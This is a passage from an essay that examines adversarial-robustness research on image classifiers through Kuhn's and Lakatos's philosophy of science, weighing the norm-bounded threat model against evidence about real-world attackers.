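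Levine and Feizi certified 20.8% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 720, close to that ceiling. Converting certificates from their earlier L1 method gave at most 6.1%. The new model was also more accurate on unaltered images, at 64.3% against 50.1%. Since pixel values come in whole steps, they could replace the random cuts with a fixed list of at most 18,000, which made the certificates exact, whereas randomized smoothing leaves a small chance of error. They ended by naming the next open problem, exact certificates of this kind for the L2 norm on images as large as ImageNet's.

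Levine and Feizi's work fits Kuhn's description of a puzzle very closely. They took a solved problem, changed one of its conditions, kept the accepted measure of success and left a further problem for their successors. They started from a gap in a family of norms and considered the possible attackers second. Levine and Feizi warned that their defence covers "only a narrow threat model".

### Kuhn's three kinds of problem

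Kuhn thought that three kinds of problem made up almost all of normal science. Scientists measure the facts that matter under the paradigm, compare facts with the theory's predictions, and articulate the theory by making it more precise or extending it to new cases. The right-hand column of the table shows one way to sort the research on norm-bounded attacks into these three kinds.

| Kind of problem | One of Kuhn's examples | Norm-bounded research |
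|---|---|---|
| Establishing significant facts | Measuring the positions of stars | Measuring the robust accuracy of published models |
| Matching facts to theory | Comparing the speed of light in air and in water | Checking whether networks are nearly linear around an image |
| Articulating the theory | Working out how the fluid theory of heat applied to compressed gases | Extending certificates to fractional norms |

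Researchers are still refining how they measure robustness. RobustBench ranks models at a single budget, but one model may be better against small changes and another against large ones. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) therefore used attacks that search for the smallest successful change to each image, which gives an estimate of robust accuracy at every budget. When they moved away from RobustBench's budget for the L2 norm on CIFAR-10, 17 models shifted by at least five places in the ranking. On ImageNet, all ten models shifted by at least two places in the L-infinity ranking. Scionis and colleagues proposed ranking models by their results across the whole range of budgets, but they still required the attacker to stay within a norm ball.

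Researchers are also still refining the formula itself. An L1 budget limits the total change to an image but not how the attacker distributes it, and L1 attacks tend to make large changes to a few values. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) tested whether the attacks depend on this by capping the change to any single value. In one test on CIFAR-10, an attacker could use the total budget of 4 by moving four values across their whole range. With a cap of 16/255, using the full budget meant altering at least 64 values, yet the attack's success rate fell only from 96.0% to 92.7%. Over 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the capped attacks kept a median of 97% of their original success. They worked much less well when the researchers trimmed a finished attack down to the cap, because the change removed by trimming was not moved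 to other values.

Examples of matching facts to theory are much rarer, because there was little theory to match. The clearest case is the test in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* that counted against the linear explanation of adversarial examples. Such a result ought to cause trouble in a field built around a theory. In this field, researchers kept using the fast gradient sign method, and those who stopped did so because they had stronger attacks. Researchers have since proposed several rival explanations and agreed on none.

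This differs from Newtonian mechanics, but the difference doesn't invalidate the comparison. Kuhn held that scientists can agree that a problem has been solved, and model their own work on the solution, without agreeing on what makes it a good one. That describes adversarial training fairly well. The field had exemplars, which are paradigms in the narrower of Kuhn's two senses, but it lacked the kind of laws that strongly guided research in his examples from physics.

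### The rules of 2019

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, the 2019 paper by Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, was the nearest thing the field had to a rulebook. Its authors included developers of the fast gradient sign method, of adversarial training with projected gradient descent, and of CleverHans and Foolbox, two widely used attack libraries. They called it a living document and planned to revise it as new kinds of mistake became common.

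Carlini and colleagues recommended an attack to start from for each of the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms, and warned against relying on the fast gradient sign method alone. They also listed checks that show whether an attack is working:

- An attack with many steps should succeed more often than one with a single step.
- A larger budget should increase the success rate, and a very large one should reduce the model to guessing.
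- An attack that uses the model's gradients should almost always beat one that does not.

If an attack that doesn't use gradients does better than one that does, the defence has probably made the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. Kuhn described a similar requirement in optics, where someone who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths must show from optical theory that its readings are wavelengths. Otherwise, colleagues may conclude that the instrument has measured nothing.

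Another rule settled what counts as defeating a defence. If a paper claims robustness to changes with an L2 length of up to 1.5, an attacker must find an adversarial example within that distance. Carlini and colleagues considered an attacker who instead succeeds with L-infinity changes of less than 0.1. On a CIFAR-10 image, such changes can have an L2 length of up to about 5.5, well beyond the claimed 1.5. Carlini and colleagues did not count this as a break, because the paper had never claimed robustness to such changes. They still regarded the result as important and useful, since it suggests that the defence may have limited practical value.

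Kuhn made the same kind of distinction about the moon's motion. He thought people who proposed changing the law of gravitation were replacing the puzzle with a new one and leaving the old one unsolved.

The rule has a good justification, because without it a critic could dismiss any defence by pointing to an attack that nobody had promised to stop, and no claim about robustness could be tested fairly. But it means that a successful attack counts against the defence and never against the choice of norm. *Popper, Kuhn, Lakatos and Aim-Oriented Empiricism* (2012) contrasts two pictures of science, both relevant here. Karl Popper thought that scientists should always try hard to refute their theories, and Carlini and colleagues asked researchers to treat their own defences that way. Kuhn thought that normal science protects its paradigm from refutation, and the rule protected the norm-bounded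 threat model in this way.

Carlini and colleagues treated the threat model as open to criticism. They called it "highly limited", asked anyone who claimed a security benefit to describe a realistic attacker, and advised researchers who proposed general defences to test them against rotations, shifts and ordinary image corruptions too. They told readers not to follow their checklist mechanically, and noted that some of the strongest defences, including that of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy every item.

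The rulebook could even count against the comparison with normal science. Kuhn argued that scientists need few explicit rules while they trust their exemplars, and that debates over legitimate methods, problems and standards are common before a field has a paradigm and again around revolutions. Carlini and colleagues wrote the rulebook because other researchers kept showing that published evaluations were wrong, which does not suggest a secure paradigm, and Gilmer and colleagues had questioned the choice of problem the year before. However, most of the rulebook's advice is about how to run a test properly and does not change the problem itself.

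### Where the comparison fails

The research differs most clearly from normal science in who judges it. Kuhn thought that specialists in the sciences are the only judges of their colleagues' achievements. He made an exception of medicine, technology and law, which exist mainly to meet a need in society. Security research resembles these exceptions because attackers do not follow the researchers' rules. Carlini wrote in 2022 that in many settings an attacker can make very large changes to an input or create a new one from scratch, and he regretted that his paper had mentioned only norm-constrained attacks. One reviewer for a security conference had told him that it was not a security paper and belonged at a machine-learning venue. It later appeared at another security conference and became one of the most cited papers in the history of such conferences.

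How much this matters depends on why someone studies the problem. Carlini and colleagues gave three common reasons: to stop real attackers, to find out how badly a system can fail, and to measure how far machines are from human abilities. A company that expects attacks can fairly complain if a defence stops none of them, but not if the research is meant to explain why networks and people classify images differently. For that purpose, specialists can set their own standards, as Kuhn expected.

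Researchers also did not know whether the problem had a solution, since no theorem guaranteed that a network could be highly accurate both on ordinary images and everywhere inside the norm ball. Kuhn gave the example of a jigsaw made of pieces taken at random from two boxes. He did not consider it a proper puzzle, because it might defeat even the cleverest solver, and so failing to solve it would not show a lack of skill.

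Human vision seemed to provide the missing assurance that the problem had a solution. Carlini and colleagues noted that an attacker could often reduce a network that outperformed people on ordinary images to random guessing, far below the accuracy of even the least informed person. If people still see a cat after every change of 8/255, then at least one system can solve the problem, but this does not show that a network trained on labelled photographs can. The evidence about people is not entirely clear either, since Carlini and colleagues also noted that people seem vulnerable to some adversarial examples when they see them only briefly.

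Kuhn's criterion partly concerns what a community takes for granted, and the field meets that part. When a defence failed, researchers usually blamed the defence or its designers' tests, and rarely concluded that the task was impossible. They had less reason for confidence than Newton's successors, whose theory had already explained the orbits of the planets. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues withstood their strongest attack on fewer than half of the test images. But Kuhn wrote that a new paradigm is at first largely a promise of success, so a modest start does not rule one out.

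Finally, much of the field moved on without a revolution. Many researchers turned to attacks on large language models, where success often means getting the model to produce harmful text, and someone has to judge whether the text is harmful. Kuhn expected scientists to give up a paradigm for a new one that solved a problem the old one could not, while keeping most of what the old one had achieved. The work on language models took up a different problem, without solving the norm-bounded problem or showing that it was misconceived, and the papers from 2025 and 2026 show that some researchers kept working on the norm-bounded problem. The lack of a revolution is weaker evidence against the comparison with normal science than it may seem, because *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* cites detailed historical studies in which Kuhn's sharp breaks are hard to find even in established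 sciences.

### Lakatos's test

The research thus fits Kuhn's account of how scientists work together much better than his account of the theories that guide them. Even a perfect fit would not show that the work was worth doing, since a stagnant speciality can also have exemplars, instruments and rules. The philosopher Imre Lakatos, who criticised Kuhn around 1970, proposed a more relevant test. In his view, scientists work in research programmes, each with a core of assumptions that its members do not question and a set of auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when something goes wrong. A programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if they only explain away known failures. Newton's programme, for example, gained support when Halley's comet returned roughly when astronomers using his theory had said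 it would.

The test needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and the norm-bounded problem only sets a target. But Gilmer and colleagues report that Goodfellow's group had intended it as an easily evaluated toy problem and hoped its solution would generalise to other problems. Their hope implies a prediction that could fail, and that prediction is the natural choice for the core of a Lakatosian programme.

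On this reading, the strongest sign of progress would be a model trained only on attacks inside one ball that also resisted other kinds of change, such as rotation or blur. It would also help if the programme's narrower predictions proved correct. The linear explanation implied that a single step along the gradient should fool a network, and the fast gradient sign method did fool one on most MNIST digits. This was a modest success, even though later evidence counted against the explanation. Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than theirs. It would be another success if years of stronger attacks lowered their network's robust accuracy only slightly, and a failure if that accuracy collapsed.

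Signs of degeneration in Lakatos's sense would include robustness that vanished just outside the norm ball used in training, and a series of defences that each blocked the last attack but failed against the next. Another sign would be researchers responding to every failure by adding another norm, without predicting what it would achieve. Kuhn expected scientists who meet an anomaly to devise ad hoc modifications of their theory, so he could have seen the same series of patched defences as normal science.

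The recent papers do not settle the matter. Levine and Feizi's theorem guaranteed their certificates before they ran any experiment, so the certificates tested no prediction about the world, although nobody could have known the model's accuracy in advance. Shirian and colleagues found a new fact about L1 attacks, but no theory of adversarial examples had predicted it. Cinà and colleagues and Scionis and colleagues repaired the methods of measurement. A better attack makes a favoured model harder to defend, so these repairs are not the excuses Lakatos had in mind.

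The answer therefore depends mostly on whether robustness inside the norm ball has carried over to anything else. Gilmer and colleagues concluded in 2018 that it had not, but adversarial training with projected gradient descent was then only about a year old.

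## The case that the rules matched no real attacker

Robustness inside the norm ball would be worth having if real attackers stayed inside the ball, even if it carried over to nothing else. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such attackers in 2018 and found none. Ian Goodfellow, one of the five authors, had helped invent the fast gradient sign method, so the criticism came partly from within the field.

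They criticised only papers that present a defence against small changes as an improvement in security. They exempted papers that study small changes for other reasons, and much of the older work on spam, malware and network intrusion. One of the spam papers used an L0 limit, but it gave a realistic reason for it.

### Five degrees of freedom

Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they are free to submit to the model. The table lists them from least freedom to most.

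| Type of input | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no person can detect | None found |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | Streaming a pirated boxing match |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that seems genuine to a person | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
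| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the required content | Sending spam or malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone |

A pirate wants to show a pay-per-view match to people who have not paid, and has to get past software that compares streams with the original. The match must remain watchable, but it does not need to look identical to the original, because the viewers want the pirate to succeed and will put up with a cropped picture or a wide border. Pirates already make such changes, and some simply film a television screen.

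Spammers and malware writers don't have to stay close to an original. A spammer can compose an image from scratch as long as it delivers the advertisement, and a malware writer can use any program that runs and does the intended damage. Someone who has stolen a phone that unlocks by face recognition has even more freedom, because no one else is watching and they can hold a mask or a model of a head up to the camera. Gilmer and colleagues cite a reported attack of this kind on the iPhone X.

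The voice assistant example is weaker, as they admitted. It assumes that someone within earshot would become suspicious and that the device does not confirm the command aloud. An attacker who did not mind the device answering would hardly mind the command sounding odd.

They found no compelling example for the first row. In many of their scenarios, a less noticeable attack would help, since the attacker could deny it more easily or use it for longer. But an attacker who failed with an invisible change could try a visible one, or start from a different input. The norm-bounded threat model comes closest to this row, because it gives the attacker a random test input and permits only small changes to it. They allowed that an example might emerge, but they had gone through more than fifty defence papers and knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system.

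### Stop signs, malware and faces

The application that defence papers mentioned most often was a stop sign altered so that a self-driving car fails to recognise it. Someone who wants cars to crash at a junction has no reason to keep the alteration small. The best-known physical attack made clearly visible changes to the sign, which count as small only in the L0 norm, if at all. Putting a bag over the sign or knocking it down takes far less skill and no knowledge of machine learning, and a sign on the ground goes unrecognised from every angle and in any light.

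Makers of self-driving cars must in any case plan for signs that have blown over or were never put up, and for pedestrians wearing T-shirts printed with road signs. Gilmer and colleagues therefore doubted the value of a classifier that resists invisible changes but recognises fewer ordinary stop signs.

Malware is a better example in one respect, because the attackers certainly exist. At least two defence papers assumed that attackers would start with a malicious file and change a small number of the features that the detector examines. Real malware writers can rewrite as much of the program as they like, and some already produce viruses that encrypt their contents and vary the code that decrypts them. They care about the detector's features only when that helps them evade detection. Biggio and colleagues' simulated attacker also started from a particular file, but the rule that it could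 only add keywords reflected a real difficulty in editing PDFs.

In the usual face recognition example, an attacker wears patterned glasses to pass as someone with permission to enter a building. If a guard is present, a high-quality mask would work better because it could fool both the guard and the software. Gilmer and colleagues found another scenario more convincing, in which a group of banned people tries to get any one member past cameras and guards. The guards don't know the group's faces but watch for odd behaviour. The group can choose whom to send and use any disguise that looks like a real face, so again there is no fixed original image.

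They made similar objections to two other examples. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines can buy a clear spray meant to overexpose photographs of the number plate, which would work even if people reviewed the pictures. A forger who makes a cash machine misread a cheque gains little, because a bank teller who compares the image with the transaction will reverse it. In each case, the attacker wants to deceive a whole system, often including people, and has an easier way to do it than computing a small change.

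### Closeness and appearance

Even an attacker who had to hide every change would not have to stay inside a norm ball. In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) concluded that closeness in an Lp norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

Small rotations and shifts show that an altered image need not be close to the original in norm for a person to see the same thing in it. In two examples on 32 × 32 images, they made a network mistake a dog for a cat and a horse for a truck, although a person still sees the same animal. At least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, the L2 distance was at least 15.83, and the L-infinity distance, which is the largest change to a single value, was at least 0.87 of the full range. RobustBench's limits for CIFAR-10 are 0.5 in the L2 norm and about 0.03 in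 the L-infinity norm.

A larger ball would not solve the problem. Gilmer and colleagues reproduced a set of pictures that are all equally far from one original in the L2 norm, although some look almost the same as it and others are obviously damaged. A ball big enough to include small rotations would therefore also include pictures that are clearly different from the original.

To test whether closeness is sufficient, Sharif and colleagues asked 399 people online to label small images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool a network, and a third saw images altered by about the same amount to fool both the network and people. For the L0 test, a team member edited handwritten digits manually, changing an average of about 35 of the 784 pixels (4.5%). For the other two norms, a program searched for changes that would fool the network while leaving the image either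 similar or dissimilar to the original, by a standard measure of visual similarity. The table shows how often people gave the correct label.

| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Unaltered | Altered to fool a network | Altered to fool people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | 4% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L-infinity, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

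The L0 result is the most damaging because people nearly always read a different digit, even though the number of altered pixels was similar to that in an earlier attack paper. A defence that required the original label for such an image would train the network to give a different answer from the one people give.

The CIFAR-10 results are less decisive because the changes were large. An L2 distance of 6 is twelve times RobustBench's budget, and an L-infinity distance of 0.1 is about three times the usual 8/255. Sharif and colleagues accepted that it might be impossible to fool people with smaller changes. So the studies do not show that an attacker can change what people see within the budgets that later became standard for CIFAR-10. The rotation evidence does not have this weakness, because a smaller ball excludes even more images that look the same.

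### Attacks that change nothing

In the simplest attack that Gilmer and colleagues described, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. They called this the test set attack, and every defence they surveyed was vulnerable to it because each made some mistakes on unaltered test inputs.

Mądry and colleagues trained one CIFAR-10 network on ordinary images and another on attacked images. The second was easier to attack with ordinary images, because it classified about 87% of them correctly, compared with about 95% for the first. If a model misclassifies a share r of ordinary images, an attacker needs 1/r tries on average to find an error, which is about 20 tries for the first network and 8 for the second. An attacker allowed 20 tries would find at least one error with a probability of about 64% against the first and 94% against the second.

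Robust accuracy averages over test images that the attacker did not choose, so it does not measure this weakness. An attacker who can choose the image needs only one that works. Twitter users found many such images for Not Hotdog, a phone app that classifies photographs by whether they show a hot dog. They fooled it with a granola bar, a traffic cone and a dachshund in a hot-dog costume, apparently without expertise in machine learning.

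Gilmer and colleagues concluded that researchers should assume a defence makes a system less secure if it increases ordinary test error. Goodfellow disagreed, and the paper includes a short section giving his view. He pointed out that the test images in an academic benchmark are a poor guide to the inputs a deployed model will receive, especially when someone is attacking it. He thought security depends on whether errors are easy to find, whether an attacker can repeat them and whether many models share them. The fast gradient sign method picks out a single point near each image, so the errors it finds occupy no volume in the input space. Yet an attacker can find them almost every time on most undefended models.

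Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, developed the point with a version of the test set attack in which the attacker repeats the first input that succeeds. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has an error rate of 2% and the attacker may submit 10,000 images. The attacker needs about 50 tries to find an error and can then submit the same image 9,950 more times, for an error rate of about 99.5%. To keep that rate to 5%, the model would have to misclassify only about one in 10,000 ordinary images. This is probably impossible for many tasks because some inputs are ambiguous, so better ordinary accuracy is not much of a defence against a persistent attacker.

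An attacker who needs one particular wrong answer needs more tries. Goodfellow's rough estimate divides the error rate by the number of classes, so with ten classes, the 20 tries at 95% accuracy become about 200. The attack is almost useless against speech recognition, where the output can be any sentence.

Goodfellow's argument counters the claim that lower ordinary error makes a model secure, but it does not show that robust accuracy measures security. He wrote that adversarial training does not help at all against the test set attack, and that certified defences have the same weakness, because a fixed model makes the same mistake every time. He proposed models that keep changing after deployment. In his simplest example, the model gives no classification for any input it has already received. An attacker could evade this rule by adding a little noise to each copy, and the model would also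 fail to classify the second copy of a legitimate email sent to two people. Goodfellow offered the example only to show that a changing model could do something that no fixed model can.

He also described a case where it is useful to average over inputs the attacker did not choose. Suppose an attacker wearing patterned glasses can find out whether they work only by walking up to a guarded entrance, risking arrest each time. The attacker can make few attempts and has only one face to start from. The share of people who could get in with the right glasses is then some indication of the risk, and a low share may deter attackers. The example plausibly describes an attacker who cannot choose the starting point, but the glasses are in plain view and nothing keeps the change inside a norm ball. Much of the deterrent effect also disappears if the attacker can buy a copy of the software and test the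 glasses at home.

### How often attackers must be present

If a defence lowers accuracy on unattacked inputs, its value depends on how often attackers are present. Gilmer and colleagues illustrated this with a graph from an earlier paper by Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow. The graph compared an undefended network with one defended by adversarial logit pairing, which trains the network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy. The defended network was more accurate overall only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

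The threshold comes from a weighted average. If a share q of the inputs comes from attackers, then

overall accuracy = (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy

The defence breaks even when the accuracy it loses on ordinary inputs equals the accuracy it gains on attacked ones:

break-even q = loss in clean accuracy / (loss in clean accuracy + gain in robust accuracy)

A break-even threshold of 7.1% means the defence gained about 13 percentage points of accuracy under attack for every point it lost on ordinary images. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues lost 7.9 points on ordinary images and was right 45.8% of the time under their strongest attack. If the undefended network got nothing right under that attack, the break-even threshold would be 7.9/(7.9 + 45.8), or about 15%.

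Kannan and colleagues' graph also included a third model, which was more accurate than the logit-pairing model on ordinary images and more robust than the undefended one. It was never the best choice, because at every value of q one of the other two had higher overall accuracy. A defence can therefore do fairly well on both measures and still not be worth using.

Goodfellow used the same graph to argue that designers should estimate what share of inputs will come from attackers. He thought it too pessimistic to assume that an attacker is always present, and in most cases too optimistic to assume that one never is. A spam filter could easily get more than 7.1% of its inputs from attackers, while an app that sorts holiday photographs might get almost none.

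But the calculation assumes that attackers follow the rules. The robust accuracies in the graph came from an L-infinity attack with ten steps. A stronger attack of the same kind would probably reduce the gain and raise the threshold. If attackers crop the image or start from a different one, and the defence doesn't help against that, the gain is zero and no share of attackers would justify the loss. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although losing an important email is worse than receiving an advertisement.

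### Evidence from practice

Gilmer and colleagues relied mainly on scenarios. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) added evidence from companies that deal with attackers every day. The team included researchers at Meta, the antivirus firm Norton and the AI security firm Robust Intelligence.

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI systems, and found no incident that resulted from an adversarial example or from an attacker who had computed gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning detector looks for phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages. According to the slides for their 2023 talk, the vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the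 training data. They examined a small number of the others closely and found tricks that had been known for decades.

So attackers cause trouble for machine-learning detectors, but apparently not by searching for small changes to a page that the detector already classifies correctly. However, an incident database contains only what people notice and report, and a phishing page does not show how its author designed it. The slides' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients is "We cannot prove it (yet)".

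A description of Facebook's spam defences helps explain why attackers might not bother with adversarial examples. The system has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including repeated attempts to probe the system, and few posts reach the deep-learning models at the bottom. Spammers also get no immediate response, so they may not know which layer caught them or why. These defences make a white-box attack look unrealistic, but they also hinder the test set attack, which depends on many tries and a clear result each time.

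The researchers also examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winning team needed 320 queries but was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Research papers usually measure the effort an attack takes by counting queries, which would leave out the time the winners spent. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on attacks and defences in the leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, and only three of them gave a cost in money.

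Companies seem to make the same judgement about costs. Konstantin Berlin, the head of AI at the security firm Sophos, wrote in 2022 that the expensive part of an adversarial example is building a tool that can produce many varied attacks without leaving a recognisable mark, not the optimisation. Since detectors already missed many attacks that were more common, he asked, "why prioritize this one?" In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most did not know how to respond to attacks on machine learning and worried mainly about tampering with training data. Practitioners' general response was "Why do so?" when other researchers asked them about countermeasures in 2022.

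These surveys are weaker evidence than the phishing data because they record what companies worry about rather than what attackers do. *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* (Anderson, 2021) cited a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models, and unprepared organisations might well fail to notice an attack.

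Some published cases that look like real attacks turn out to be demonstrations. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, and well-known papers that present their attacks as practical. In some, academics attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved anything a real attacker wanted.

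More recent work has not produced a clear counterexample. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect intruders in network traffic, argues that real attackers cannot see such a model's gradients, that outsiders cannot query the systems, and that the measured features depend on one another too closely for an attacker to alter them freely. It also claims that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients, but for this it cites only earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues, not a new search of incidents.

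*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) comes closer to a counterexample, because it reports attacks on a detector in use. Its attack uses gradients to find promising positions in a file and then tries different changes there. The paper acknowledges the objection that real attackers do not compute gradients, and replies that they could choose changes at random and keep the best ones. This is a fair reply to the title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper, since an attacker can search for small changes without gradients. The paper shows that attackers could do this to a real product, but it does not show that any have.

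### Preparing for attacks that have not happened

A lack of recorded attacks would not reassure most security researchers. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledged that nobody can rule out a powerful future attacker who targets the models inside real systems. On this view, defences should be in place before attacks happen, because waiting for the first one means letting it harm people.

Predictions of such attacks have so far been unreliable. In 2020, the consultancy Gartner predicted that by 2022, 30% of cyberattacks would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or adversarial examples. Apruzzese and colleagues cited this as a warning that practitioners had ignored, but their own search in 2022 found no incident caused by an adversarial example. One search cannot rule out future attacks, and a cautious designer might still want to prepare for them.

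The argument from caution supports only part of the norm-bounded threat model. It is a good reason to assume that the attacker knows every parameter, even though most real attackers know less. But the threat model also requires the attacker to start from a random image and change it only slightly, and most real attackers have more freedom than that. Caution is no reason to assume that future attackers will be so restricted. If anything, it is a reason to study attackers who know every parameter and face neither restriction.

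Some defenders can also respond after an attack begins. The operator of a spam filter can repeatedly collect new messages and retrain the filter. Gilmer and colleagues praised an earlier filter designed to cope with deliberately misspelled words, a trick that spammers were using at the time. It stopped a common kind of spam, though not every possible message. A social network can also ban a user after the first attempt to upload a forbidden picture, which limits how much an attacker can learn by trial and error.

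Gilmer and colleagues asked anyone who claimed a security benefit to describe at least one plausible system and attacker for which the rules made sense. They suggested that researchers who could not do this drop the security claim and present the work as a contribution to machine learning. They did not ask researchers to ignore future threats.

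## The case for the norm ball: minimum requirement, model problem and basic research

Researchers who drop the claim about real attackers can still defend studying the norm-bounded problem. Some consider resistance to tiny changes a minimum requirement for a safe model. Others treat the problem as a simplified version of a harder one, or use adversarial examples to study how neural networks work. These defences depend on different evidence, so one can fail without the others failing.

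### A minimum requirement

Mangal and colleagues concede much of the case against the norm-bounded threat model. They repeat the objections that it is too weak, because real attackers can make larger changes, and too strong, because it assumes attackers can control every input value exactly. They also admit the research's practical impact is unclear, since companies deploy vulnerable models and rarely use certified defences. They nevertheless call robustness inside the ball "a minimal requirement" for using a model safely where security is critical.

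A simple inequality captures the logic. If a real attacker can make every change inside the norm ball and others besides, then

accuracy against the real attacker ≤ accuracy inside the norm ball

because searching a larger set can only turn up more failures. A model that fails on half the test images inside the ball will therefore fail on at least half against this attacker.

The inequality holds only if the attacker can make every small change in the norm ball. A pirate streaming a boxing match can, because the match stays watchable when every pixel changes slightly. Someone putting stickers on a road sign cannot set each pixel in a car's camera image, and a malware writer editing a PDF can add keywords but not easily remove them. A classifier might fail inside the ball and still resist every attack the last two can make. The objection that the threat model is too strong therefore damages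 this defence more than the objection that it is too weak.

Even where the inequality holds, accuracy inside the ball is only an upper limit on accuracy against a real attacker. Suppose a model is 45% accurate inside the ball and 5% accurate against a real attacker. A new defence could raise the first figure to 70% and leave the second at 5%. The second could even fall if the defence causes more mistakes on unaltered images, as adversarial training did on CIFAR-10. A necessary condition is useful for ruling models out, but a model can come closer to meeting it without becoming any safer. Anyone defending years of work on accuracy inside the ball therefore has to show that the work also raises accuracy against real attackers.

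Mangal and colleagues have another version of the argument that doesn't depend on what attackers can do. They call a model "conceptually sound" if it relies on features that people would accept as reasons for its answer. They imagine a classifier that fails this test by labeling a cat "dog" because there is a tennis ball in the picture, which may often be true of dogs in the training images. An adversarial change means nothing to a person, so a model that changes its answer because of one must also be relying on something irrelevant. Resisting such changes is therefore necessary for conceptual soundness, but it isn't sufficient, because a model could ignore every faint pattern and still rely on tennis balls.

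### Why a proof needs a ball

The norm ball also gives certified defences an exact property to prove. Mangal and colleagues argue that nobody can formally specify which images look alike to a person. A second neural network could assess the similarity, but an attacker might fool both networks at once, which would make any certificate that relied on the second one worthless.

Gilmer and colleagues had run into the same difficulty but drew a different conclusion. They noted that some of the best measures of image similarity use deep networks, whose robustness was itself in question. They proposed training a model on some kinds of content-preserving change and testing it on kinds left out of training. This test covers more realistic changes but only estimates robustness, while a certificate proves it for every point of a less realistic set. The choice between them depends on whether one prefers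 weak evidence about the right question or a proof about a narrower one. Kuhn's warning applies here, since a community that insists on proof will tend to neglect threats it cannot state precisely enough to prove anything about them.

A rotated photograph can lie far outside the norm ball around the original, but a single number, the angle, describes the rotation. A certifier can try to prove that the answer stays the same for every angle between −10 and 10 degrees, a range that is itself a norm ball in one dimension. Mangal and colleagues cite several methods of this kind as a reason to call norm-bounded robustness the "bedrock" for other kinds. These methods support the mathematics of norm balls more than they support the usual ball of pixel changes. They also work only for changes that a few numbers can describe, which excludes a spammer who composes a new image. Mangal and colleagues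 also cite findings that robustness to small pixel changes improves robustness to other changes, but that is an empirical question.

A certifier can also run after deployment, checking each input as it arrives. The system answers only if it can prove that no change of size ε or less would alter its answer. If an attacker has moved an image by at most ε, the original lies inside the ball around the altered copy, so any answer the system gives is the one the model would have given for the original. This holds even for attacks that nobody has invented yet. The check doesn't protect against an image made from scratch, which has no original. If the model was wrong about an original, it will also be wrong about the copy. An attacker can also make the system refuse to answer by submitting inputs that fail the check.

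A minimum requirement would be unreasonable if a model could meet it only by becoming less accurate. Mangal and colleagues argue that this conflict is avoidable. If images of different classes are at least 2ε apart, the balls of radius ε around them do not overlap, so a classifier can give every point in a ball the label of the image at its centre and be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. They cite evidence that standard datasets have this separation. The argument proves that such a classifier exists but not that training will find it, and Mangal and colleagues acknowledge that one that is easy to certify may need a larger network.

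### A model problem

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy hoped that a solution to their toy problem would apply to other problems. The toy problem is easy to score because every point in a norm ball is given the label of the image at its center, so researchers can test a model on vast numbers of images that nobody has looked at.

These images are still a tiny fraction of all possible images. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 lets each value take at most 17 of its 256 settings, so the ball contains at most (17/256)^3,072 of the total, or about one in 10^3,618. Most of the others are meaningless noise, but they also include every recognisable photograph of that size outside the balls around the test images. Gilmer and colleagues point out that automatically evaluating a model on the rest of the space is difficult.

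Simplifying a problem is not a flaw in itself. Galileo's ball rolling between two slopes was also a toy problem, and Huygens and Bernoulli could build on its solution because the same physical principle governed pendulums and flowing water. A good toy problem has a score that researchers can trust, keeps whatever makes the real problem hard, and has no easy solution that depends on the simplification.

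Defences were harder to score on the norm-bounded problem than its inventors had hoped. The labels take no extra work, but finding the worst point in each ball is computationally very hard. Gilmer and colleagues wrote that, by 2018, three papers had shown a combined 18 proposed defences to be less robust than their designers had reported. They found it "disquieting" that the field relied so heavily on a single measure that later work so often corrected.

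The norm-ball problem kept some of the real difficulty, because an opponent still searches for the model's worst mistake. But it removed the attacker's choice of starting point and the need to decide whether an altered input still has the same content. These are a large part of spam filtering, where a model can learn to ignore small changes to old messages without learning to recognise new ones.

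The easy solution was adversarial training, which exploits the defender's advance knowledge of the ball's shape and size. Gilmer and colleagues observed that the best solutions essentially optimised the score directly. A high score obtained this way can be a real achievement, and on CIFAR-10 it was a difficult one, but it no longer measures what the benchmark was meant to test.

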